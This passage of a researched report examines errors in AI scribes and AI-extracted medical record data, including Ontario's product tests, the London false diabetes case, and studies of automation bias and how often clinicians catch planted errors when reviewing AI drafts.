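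The census has other limits. It covers English-language primary care and outpatient visits, none with real patients, and has no human-written notes of the same visits for comparison. The models could verify only errors that Claude had proposed, so nobody knows how many it missed. The authors work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, though they released their method and used none of the company's commercial products. The most important limit here is that no clinician reviewed and signed the notes, so the census cannot measure how many of the errors confirmation would have caught.

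### Ontario's tests of 20 approved products

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 AI scribes the Canadian province approved for health professionals to buy had made errors in the province's tests. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent all the vendors the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

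Nine of the 20 products fabricated information. Some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and one note said "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of those did so in both.

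Two recordings are too few to give an error rate for any product. Every vendor received the same two, so a single unclear drug name could also account for all 12 wrong drugs. But the test may have been easier than real use. Vendors generated the notes themselves and submitted them with a signed statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General noted that without a live demonstration, a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the results.

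The products could pass despite these errors because accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, and had no minimum score. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight but agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases.

Ontario also had no way of knowing whether doctors checked the notes AI scribes wrote. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors with digital tools, had issued guidance on reviewing the notes, but the software was not required to make doctors attest that they had reviewed them. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore such a requirement with vendors. The Auditor General cited England's rule that scribes register as Class I medical devices as an example of stronger control. Eleven weeks later, the UK regulator,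 the MHRA, decided to exempt ordinary summarizing scribes.

Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, defended the government by telling Global News that the errors occurred before doctors began using the products. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, officials added that doctors must review the notes and that they had received no reports of patient harm from the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone would have to notice the harm and trace it to a sentence in a note before reporting it.

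Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objected that the test covered products from 2024 and that newer ones are better. He added that "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review". His first objection is fair, and the audit can't show how the same products perform now. But tests of scribes for the census in June and August 2026 still found wrong drugs and invented facts. His second depends on how well clinicians review the notes, which neither he nor the audit measured.

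Other commentators sided with the Auditor General. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* notes that doctors did not have to choose an approved scribe, but had been assured that the approved ones met provincial requirements for clinical functions. A doctor who relied on that assurance might reasonably have expected fewer errors than the evaluators had already seen.

### Comparisons with notes written by people

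According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored each note on 10 aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points, without knowing who or what had written it.

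The human notes scored higher on average than the AI notes in all five cases. For a back pain visit with background noise, they scored more than twice as high, at 43.8 points against 20.3. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives scores of 42.2 and 34.8 for a chest pain visit in which both speakers wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a nurse's visit with a heart failure patient. In the two cases with accented speech, the differences were not statistically significant.

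Poor sound clearly matters, but it can't fully explain the lower scores, because the AI notes still scored 5.6 points lower on the heart failure visit, the one case without noise, masks or accents. Across all the cases, HealthDay (2026) reports that the scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points out of 5, which fits the omissions Biro found.

These scores measure overall quality rather than count errors, so a badly organized note can lose points without containing anything false. The scoring method also has a poor record. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of an earlier version of the method, in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes had almost no correlation (0.07). Reddy's team used six raters for each note, which should average out some of the disagreement. The comparison also favored the humans in one respect, because they wrote from a recording,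 without a patient in front of them or others waiting.

A smaller study with notes from real appointments, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, had the opposite result. It compared 18 pairs of notes, and the AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' own. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized, while the clinicians' were slightly more accurate. Busy clinicians write shorter notes than volunteers in a study, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one product and found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians', though every author had links to the vendor.

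The quality of AI notes may also depend on the patient's age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of scribes in emergency departments, describes a study that compared one AI product with human scribes across 710 visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that Reddy's study did not examine notes after a clinician had edited them. The study therefore describes the draft that reaches the reviewer, as do the census and the Ontario tests. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told the same publication that scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which hides omissions because the rest of the note still reads well.

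### What the note tests reveal about discrete fields

Biro, Fox and colleagues, the Ontario evaluators and Reddy's team all judged written notes. None measured how often software suggests a wrong code for a problem list, misreads a hospital letter or puts a wrong number in a nurse's flowsheet, so their error rates can't be applied directly to those tasks. A tool that only has to find a blood pressure might do better than a scribe that writes a full page, but it might do worse if it discards the surrounding sentence.

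The census does show errors in the kinds of information that discrete fields hold. Besides the 111 findings on allergies and medication, there were 21 on laboratory values for diabetes and 13 on vital signs, which together make up almost a quarter of the total. In one note, an HbA1c result the patient remembered as about 7.7% became 7.0%. In another, a temperature the patient had taken at home became 13.7°C and appeared among the clinician's measurements. The laboratory and vital-sign errors each came from just four consultations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

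A simple range check could keep a temperature of 13.7°C out of a flowsheet, since no conscious patient has a temperature that low. It would not stop an incorrect HbA1c of 7.0%, because that result is plausible, so a person needs to compare it with the source.

Fox and colleagues chose not to search for errors in drug and code terminology, so they have no figures for mapping errors, such as turning "diabetes" into a code for type 2. They also did not test what a scribe does when the conversation conflicts with an existing record, for example when the allergy list includes penicillin and the patient says she has no allergies. Such conflicts will be common wherever software updates lists that already have entries.

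Better capture may help with some fields. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Menz and colleagues (2026) with simulated medication histories, in which adding video removed almost all the omissions seen with audio alone, presumably because a camera can record the label on a box of tablets that the patient holds up without naming. Video would not help with a scanned letter, where all the information is already on the page.

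In some of the notes that listed the thumb splint as applied, the plan contradicted this, so an attentive reader could have noticed the conflict without the recording. A discrete field has no surrounding text that could reveal such a conflict.

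## How one-click review lets errors through

With one-click review, a clinician can confirm an entry without noticing that the note contradicts itself about a thumb splint. Wrong entries can get through in at least nine ways. Some of these are supported by direct evidence from people confirming AI output in health records, while the evidence for others comes from programmers, radiologists and other people whose work only partly resembles confirmation.

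| Failure | Possible sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without reading | Someone signs a long draft seconds after opening it | Some direct, from notes that clinicians signed unedited |
| Acceptance of many items at once | Several entries have the same reviewer and the same time to the second | Inferred from how products work |
| Omission | The source contains a fact that the signed record lacks | Direct, from individual cases |
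| Plausible wording | The reviewer edited the sentences around an error and left the error | Direct cases, borrowed experiments |
| Hidden or deleted source | Nobody opened the letter, transcript or recording before acceptance | Inferred from products and deletion policies |
| Late review | Many hours separate the visit from the signature | Direct on the delay, borrowed on memory |
| Absent reviewer | The person who confirmed did not see the patient | Argument and individual cases |
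| Interruption or wrong version | A corrected draft exists, but the record holds the earlier one | Direct, from one reported case |
| Rare errors | Reviewers miss more of the same errors when errors are scarce | Borrowed |

A sign only justifies a closer look. A careful clinician may read every line of a batch and then accept it with one click.

### Acceptance without reading, one item or many

Reading a page-long draft takes a minute or two, while signing it takes a second. After some weeks of mostly accurate drafts, a busy clinician has little reason to keep reading every line. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (2026), Preston, Habli and colleagues expect clinicians to start treating AI notes as "good enough" and checking them less closely. Hospitals may unintentionally encourage this, because they introduce AI scribes to save time and a clinician who reviews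 slowly seems to be wasting the benefit. The article is a viewpoint that draws on research into automation and doesn't measure how quickly review deteriorates.

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls poor monitoring of a usually reliable machine "automation complacency". It also warns that automation bias is more likely under time pressure and heavy workloads, which are common reasons for buying an AI scribe. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published research, found some studies suggesting that non-specialists and resident doctors benefit from AI help but are also more prone to accept it uncritically. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* describes the possibility that checks on AI-written documentation weaken while still complying with the rules on paper, but it does not identify a point at which verification stops working.

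Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, cites a pilot at University of California, Davis Health in which clinicians signed nearly 15% of AI notes without editing them. Some of those notes presumably needed no edits, so the figure doesn't show how many went unread. In the same pilot, one AI note listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it, and another included an instruction to start aspirin that nobody had prescribed.

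Batch acceptance makes it easier to skip the reading. Suppose the software finds six items in the hospital letter, and all are correct except "diabetes". With an "accept all" button, the reviewer can make one decision about whether the whole list looks right instead of six separate ones. A list that starts with the woman's familiar blood pressure and ramipril looks right. To reject only "diabetes", the reviewer has to give up the single click and deal with the items separately.

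Rejecting an AI tool's output can involve far more than a few clicks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example in which a tool flags a thyroid nodule as suspicious, but the doctor considers it a harmless cyst. To override the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and accept liability if the tool was right. Rejecting a line on a problem list involves much less work and risk, but accepting it is still easier. Finding out how many extra errors batch acceptance lets through would take an experiment comparing it with item-by-item review.

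### Omissions, plausible wording and missing sources

When a summary omits something, the reviewer has no line on the screen to question. The Next Web describes a summary in England that left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A patient who never sees that instruction may run out of tablets.

In another of its examples, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and some other diseases. The scribe dropped "null", leaving a phrase that still looked like an ordinary finding, and the patient was wrongly told of the damage. A third summary recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. That instruction had no source in the consultation and is better described as a fabrication, although The Next Web attributes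 the errors to real sentences that came out slightly wrong.

Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, reports in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that several patients found errors that a health professional had missed. One of these patients, also a health professional, spotted a false diagnosis in a summary and later heard it described as a typo. These cases are direct evidence that errors get past clinicians, but little evidence of how often. Healthwatch received 44 stories from people who chose to respond, and people can report only the errors they recognize. The organization also says it is unclear whether AI summaries contain more inaccuracies than clinicians' own.

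Reviewers who read the extracted data can still miss errors that are plausibly worded. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested this in programming, where an AI agent gave 36 participants correct work, work that visibly failed, or work with a silent defect. The study recorded where participants looked, what they did, and how confident they said they were. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw that evidence but misread it.

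Each of these mistakes could occur with the hospital letter. A reviewer might check only that "diabetes" is a real diagnosis and belongs to the right patient. She might never open page two. Or she might open it, see the HbA1c of 38 and conclude that the patient's diabetes is well controlled. The comparison has limits because programmers can test a program by running it, and clinicians can't test a note that way. Clinicians also know their patients, so they have more to go on than study participants, who have only the task.

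A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents. People missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a clinician's confidence in a note is weak evidence that the note is right.

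If the source is hidden or gone, the reviewer can only check whether the suggestion contradicts itself. This can catch errors when parts of the suggestion conflict, as they did in some of the thumb splint notes, but not when the software has invented details that fit together. The false summary in the London man's record listed drugs and doses alongside his supposed illnesses, so the treatment seemed to support the diagnoses. A reviewer could have found that both were false only by reading the hospital's letter or asking the patient.

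Product design and privacy policies can leave reviewers without a source to check against. Some products show only the finished suggestion, and deletion policies such as Royal Devon's remove the source soon afterwards. Atiku found that the safety cases and supplier checks required of organizations don't define what support a clinician needs to detect an omission or a hallucination in a particular consultation. An organization can therefore complete all the required paperwork and still buy a product that doesn't show its staff the source.

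### Late reviewers and absent ones

A scribe usually finishes its draft after the patient has left, so the clinician has to check it from memory. Preston and colleagues point out that this is especially hard after several similar consultations. A doctor who saw four patients with sore throats in the morning may not remember in the evening which one mentioned a rash.

The scribe may also weaken the clinician's memory of the visit. AHRQ describes the generation effect, in which people retain information better when they produce it than when they only read it. A clinician who writes a note has to recall and arrange the details of the visit, and one who reads a draft may remember fewer of them. The draft can also influence the clinician's thinking. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants worried that AI summaries would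 unduly affect clinical reasoning.

The Chicago pilot showed that these delays happen. The generation effect is a good reason to expect clinicians to miss more errors the next day, but it comes from general research on memory, which doesn't show how many more they would miss.

A reviewer who wasn't in the room has no memory of the visit to check the note against. The psychiatric study reports that an AI scribe described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. The psychiatrist who saw the patient could have corrected this, but a colleague clearing the queue would have had no reason to doubt it. Preston and colleagues worry about a similar problem later in the process, when AI records something the doctor and patient only discussed as a firm plan. A secretary booking the referral then has to work out what the doctor meant.

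A reviewer's absence from the appointment matters less when the data comes from a letter. The consultant's letter contains everything the practice needs to record from it, so an administrator with the letter and the extracted entry open can check the words "diabetes excluded" as well as anyone. For a note of a conversation, the transcript is at best a partial substitute for having been there. The evidence here consists of individual examples and argument, and doesn't compare the share of errors caught by reviewers who were present with the share caught by those who weren't.

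### The false diabetes diagnosis in London

The London man received the invitation to diabetic eye screening late one evening. He told Nolan that he briefly worried he had diabetes without knowing it, then decided the letter must be an administrative mistake. He and the nurse found the entry at the routine blood test the next day, and he later requested his full medical records.

Nolan reviewed those records. The summary marked "generated by Annie AI" dated from around the time of his tonsillitis but didn't mention it. Instead it listed chest pain and shortness of breath, which he hadn't had, and attributed them to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It dated his supposed type 2 diabetes to late the previous year. The hospital, in "Health City", and its postcode were both made up. According to the man and several of his other medical records, none of the diagnoses or drug details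 were true.

The records therefore show what entered his file and that Annie generated it. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke to Nolan for the NHS, gave an account of how it got past a reviewer. He said a medical summariser, a staff member who condenses incoming documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and was working on an updated version. The summariser was then distracted, he said, and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble called this a "one-off case of human error" at a practice that made "limited use of supervised AI". Anima Health, which makes Annie, did not respond to Nolan's questions about the case.

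Noble's account is believable, since anyone who read the summary would probably have noticed "Health City". But such an obviously false address could equally mean that nobody read the summary. An audit log or a saved copy of the corrected draft might settle the question, but Nolan's article mentions neither. The claim that the error was a one-off is weaker. The error was discovered because a healthy young man received an odd letter and a nurse asked about it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not know of such an error, and that human mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when AI summaries are completely inaccurate.

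If Noble is right, the summariser did the hardest part of the job by noticing the error, but was interrupted before finishing the correction and saving the right version. The false version could still be saved, and it entered the record. A test that measured only whether reviewers spotted the error would have counted it as caught, even though it was in the signed record.

The consequences apparently reached beyond the practice when the patient was invited to screening. A patient less sure of his own health might have accepted the diagnosis.

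### Why people miss rare errors

Accurate software can make its remaining errors harder to catch. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target in a series of displays. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

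Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mainly change how much evidence they require before deciding they have found one. They do not generally become worse at telling a target from everything else. A leading theory adds a second threshold for how long someone searches before giving up. A reviewer who has just accepted 200 correct suggestions may therefore need a stronger reason to reject the next, and may spend less time looking for one.

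In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital over nine months. They added the cases slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer.

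The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were clearly visible, since all six laboratory readers found them. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but that difference could have been due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and each test case in the clinic went to only one of the 14 radiologists. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That makes the rarity of cancer in the clinic the most likely explanation, though the design can't exclude others.

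Whether errors in AI suggestions are rare depends on what counts as an error. By the lenient standard in the August 2026 census, almost every draft contained something worth correcting, so reviewers see small faults all the time. Serious errors are less common. Bala reports that 94.7% of the notes in the California pilot had none, so about one note in 19 had at least one. False diagnoses are rarer still as a share of all the sentences or coded items that a reviewer passes. If the low-prevalence effect applies, it would therefore most impair reviewers' ability to detect the errors that matter most.

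Reading a draft also differs from searching an image because the reviewer has to understand the text and often compare it with something else. But the image studies are a better guide than older vigilance research in one respect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that participants in the older research watched for brief signals, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A draft note also stays on the screen, so the problem is mainly that the reviewer stops looking.

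The effect of rarity may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. When participants received feedback on their accuracy, they became more reluctant to report abnormal cells when these were rare. Without feedback, rarity did not significantly change their threshold for reporting. Clinicians seldom find out whether a suggestion they accepted was right, so rarity may affect them less. But radiologists in routine screening rarely get immediate feedback either, and those in Evans's study still missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

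*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. It is reasonable to expect something similar when clinicians confirm AI-extracted data, but the share of wrong diagnoses they miss may not match the 30% of cancers that radiologists missed.

### The dispute over vigilance as a safeguard

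Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, 2024) that people are prone to error and that their vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe. They suggested ways to design systems so that human vigilance works better, without proposing to remove clinicians from the process.

Later critics have focused more on how the arrangement affects clinicians. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), says AI assistance risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. Preston and colleagues add that research across industries has found that neither training nor accountability is a viable solution to overreliance on automation. If so,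 reminding everyone to read carefully after a missed error probably does little to prevent more errors.

Much of the disagreement is about why review fails. If the main causes are haste, batch-confirm buttons and missing sources, more time and better screens should make clinicians good checkers. Research on rare targets suggests that some of the problem would remain, because people miss rare things even with unlimited time. Controlled tests of automation bias are also relevant to this question.

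The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Price that allows for both explanations. Price thinks rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where funding is short. For now, he wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited checking roles, supported by training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant clinician oversight.

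An essay published in JAMA in August 2026 took a more radical position. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, the essay argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, adding people to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla, whose financial interests don't make the argument wrong. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that practicing physicians sharply disagree. The essay concerns diagnosis and treatment rather than record-keeping, and AI did not outperform people at writing notes in the Veterans Health Administration's comparison, where the human versions scored higher.

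One argument for clinician review is that the clinician saw the patient. AI scribes reduce a visit to text and lose facial expressions, movement, emotion and meaningful silences, according to a University of Edinburgh review summarized by Epocrates, a medical reference service. A second AI program could compare a note with the transcript and detect that "null" had disappeared, but the transcript would not show that a patient described as euphoric had looked miserable, or that the doctor had seen a rash and never mentioned it aloud. Bala similarly contrasts a proofreader, who checks whether words are correct, with a physician, who checks whether they are true.

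Patients can sometimes do this too, so Bala overstates the case in saying that only a physician can. The patient was also present, and the people who wrote to Healthwatch England had caught errors that their clinicians missed. A patient usually knows better than the doctor whether she takes a drug or whether the cancer was her mother's or her grandmother's. She is much less likely to know what the doctor heard through the stethoscope or which diagnosis the doctor was considering, so the clinician may be the only person who can recognize a mistake in those entries.

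Clinicians' knowledge is a strong reason to keep them involved, but a weak argument for one-click review, because a clinician can click without using it. That knowledge also helps with only some of the data. The doctor who examined the woman's knees is especially well placed to check the sentence about swelling, but she has no such advantage with a dose in a hospital letter about a consultation she did not attend. Comparing the extracted data with the letter line by line would be more useful there than relying on her vigilance.

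## How many errors reviewers catch in controlled tests

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which errors the drafts contained before review. Signed records don't preserve that information, so researchers run tests with drafts whose errors they have already identified or have planted on purpose (seeded errors). They then count how many of those errors remain after review.

Biro and colleagues (2025) reported one such test in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited before "sending" them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and that four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics'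 *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so the catch rate was 25% to 35% per error. Five physicians dealt adequately with the error involving the child's ketoacidosis, the low end of the range. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

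These rates are rough because there were so few reviewers. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is 9% to 49% for an error that 5 of 20 people caught, and 15% to 59% for one that 7 caught. The intervals overlap too much to show whether any error was harder to catch than another. They also account only for chance variation in which physicians took part. The test used only four of the many errors a draft can contain, and a different four might have given a quite different average.

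Of the 20 physicians, 7 to 9 (35–45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another 4 to 8 must have edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

### From patient messages to record entries

Two of the four errors were failures of clinical judgment. The draft with the ketoacidosis error was internally consistent, so a physician had to recognize the disease from the patient's message. A reviewer checking a suggestion against the invented hospital letter only has to find the words "diabetes excluded". This is easier, so reviewers could catch more than a third of errors in extracted data if the source is on the screen and they look at it.

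Other differences suggest that errors in extracted data may be harder to catch. A reply to a patient is short, and the physicians had the patient's question in front of them. A visit note is usually longer, and its source may be a conversation that nobody kept a record of. The patient also reads the reply attentively and may write back if the advice makes no sense, while many codes on a problem list have no such reader. Of the four errors, the typo in the drug name most resembles an extraction error, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it too.

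An earlier study of messages suggests how a draft can influence even people who edit it. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists answer questions from simulated cancer patients, then edit replies drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts differed clearly in content from the doctors' own replies, but not significantly from the original drafts. Instructions to come in for an examination were less common in the drafts than in the doctors' own replies, while education and self-care advice were more common.

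The doctors' replies also agreed more in clinical content when they edited drafts than when they wrote alone. Agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians may adopt the software's assessment instead of using the software only to phrase their own.

Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits, so a doctor who stays close to a draft is not always making a mistake. The doctors judged that 11 of 156 assessed drafts risked severe harm if sent unedited, and one risked death. Most of these drafts conveyed the wrong level of urgency. The study gives no catch rate because it examined how drafts influence the content of replies and did not plant errors. It does show that a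 doctor can edit a draft and still end up with the software's assessment of the case.

### Editing hospital summaries and visit notes

Tests with clinical notes have mostly measured the quality of the finished note, which reveals less about reviewers than counting the known errors they caught would. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, argues that safe use requires a competent reviewer and a review that actually happens. It adds, "The published evidence speaks to neither." Studies of scribes have concentrated on time and workload.

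A study at NYU Langone, a New York health system, comes fairly close to a controlled test of how well reviewers catch errors. Resident doctors edited drafts of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. AI had written some of the drafts and physicians had written the others. Attending physicians then compared the edited versions. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that they rated the AI-drafted summaries as more complete. But in 52 of 200 evaluations (26%), they found less invented content in the physician-drafted version, while in 19 (9.5%) they found less in the AI-drafted one. They found no difference in the other 129.

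Residents left more fabrication behind when they started from an AI draft than from a physician's. Most of the differences were slight, and the physician drafts could have contained fewer fabrications to begin with. Nobody knew how many each draft had originally contained, so the residents might have caught most of them or very few. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, Small, one of the researchers, said that errors get into charts all the time, and that busy people copy and paste without realizing what an error or two may lead to. The health system planned a randomized trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time.

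Another experiment, at Yale, reversed the usual order of work. Forty-seven first-year medical students wrote a note on a simulated visit, then received one by Abridge's AI scribe and could revise their own. Raters scored both versions of each student's note without knowing which was which. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) reports almost no change, except in the section on the patient's chief complaint, where the number of fully acceptable notes fell from 21 to 16 and unacceptable ones rose from 3 to 7.

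The likely reason is that full marks for that section required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes mentioned there. Some students had apparently written the duration down and then removed it to match the tidier AI version. If so, they removed correct information while reviewing, and a catch rate would not count that as an error. The evidence is thin because the researchers tested ten sections without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and this result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the rest of the note, the students kept their own content where the scribe had left something out. They had an advantage over most clinicians who use a scribe, because they had done the thinking before they saw the draft.

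### What people do when the software is wrong

Much of the stronger experimental evidence on automation bias concerns software that gives advice, such as a drug warning or an X-ray reading. Some of these experiments also measured how people performed without the software. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether a physician who misses an error in an AI draft would have made the same error unaided.

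In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 Australian medical students nine cases each. Every case listed drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In three cases, the prescribing system warned about the dangerous drug. In another three, it didn't warn about the dangerous drug but raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the last three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew that it wouldn't. The students could consult a drug reference throughout.

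Students avoided the dangerous drug in 92% of cases when the system gave correct warnings, 51% when it gave none, and 22% when it warned about the wrong drug. False alarms also led students to leave out the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without warnings.

Poor instructions are unlikely to explain these results. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should "always double check" with the drug reference, and that they should take the same care as with a real patient. A missing alert resembles an omission in AI-extracted data, and a false alert resembles a fabricated suggestion. But the students had to judge whether a drug was safe, which takes more knowledge than matching a record entry to a letter, and more than half of them rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

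Lyell and colleagues also tested whether complexity and interruptions affected automation bias. Some cases had 17 pieces of information instead of 6, and in others the students had to stop and calculate a dose. Neither made a measurable difference. This fits poorly with the official account of the London case, which blamed a distraction. But the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect, and one calculation per case is a mild interruption compared with those in a general practice.

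Experience offers some protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a rating they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right ones presumably improved accuracy. The radiologists' unaided accuracy would probably have been somewhere in between.

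The harm can look smaller in studies that report unaided accuracy. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged whether patients had particular diagnoses. On the cases that the AI got wrong, they were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing the wrong answer lowered their accuracy by ten percentage points, but most of their errors would have happened anyway because the cases were hard. The experiment also tested selective prediction, in which the software withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. This brought accuracy on the same cases back to 62%, but it increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that the patient didn't have the diagnosis, which would be a serious problem for a tool that leaves uncertain diagnoses off a list of suggestions.

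People also defer to bad advice from other people. The article on imaging agents cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate however it was labeled. An administrator's wrong note on a hospital letter might therefore mislead a doctor as much as a wrong note from the software, and labeling a note "AI-generated" may not, on its own, make reviewers much more careful.

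Reviewers sometimes catch most of the computer's errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. The error still led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians may have done so much better than the radiologists and the students partly because they could check the tracing itself, and partly because many doctors learn to distrust the computer's interpretation.

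Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed this kind of evidence and concluded that the findings of harm come from single studies or limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Randomized trials in breast screening and colonoscopy, however, found that AI support improved detection. Wrong advice can therefore harm individual decisions even when the software improves the average result, and a hospital that looks only at average accuracy would miss that harm.

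### Trials that trained or warned physicians

AI errors can mislead physicians even after training in AI literacy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in the subject. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

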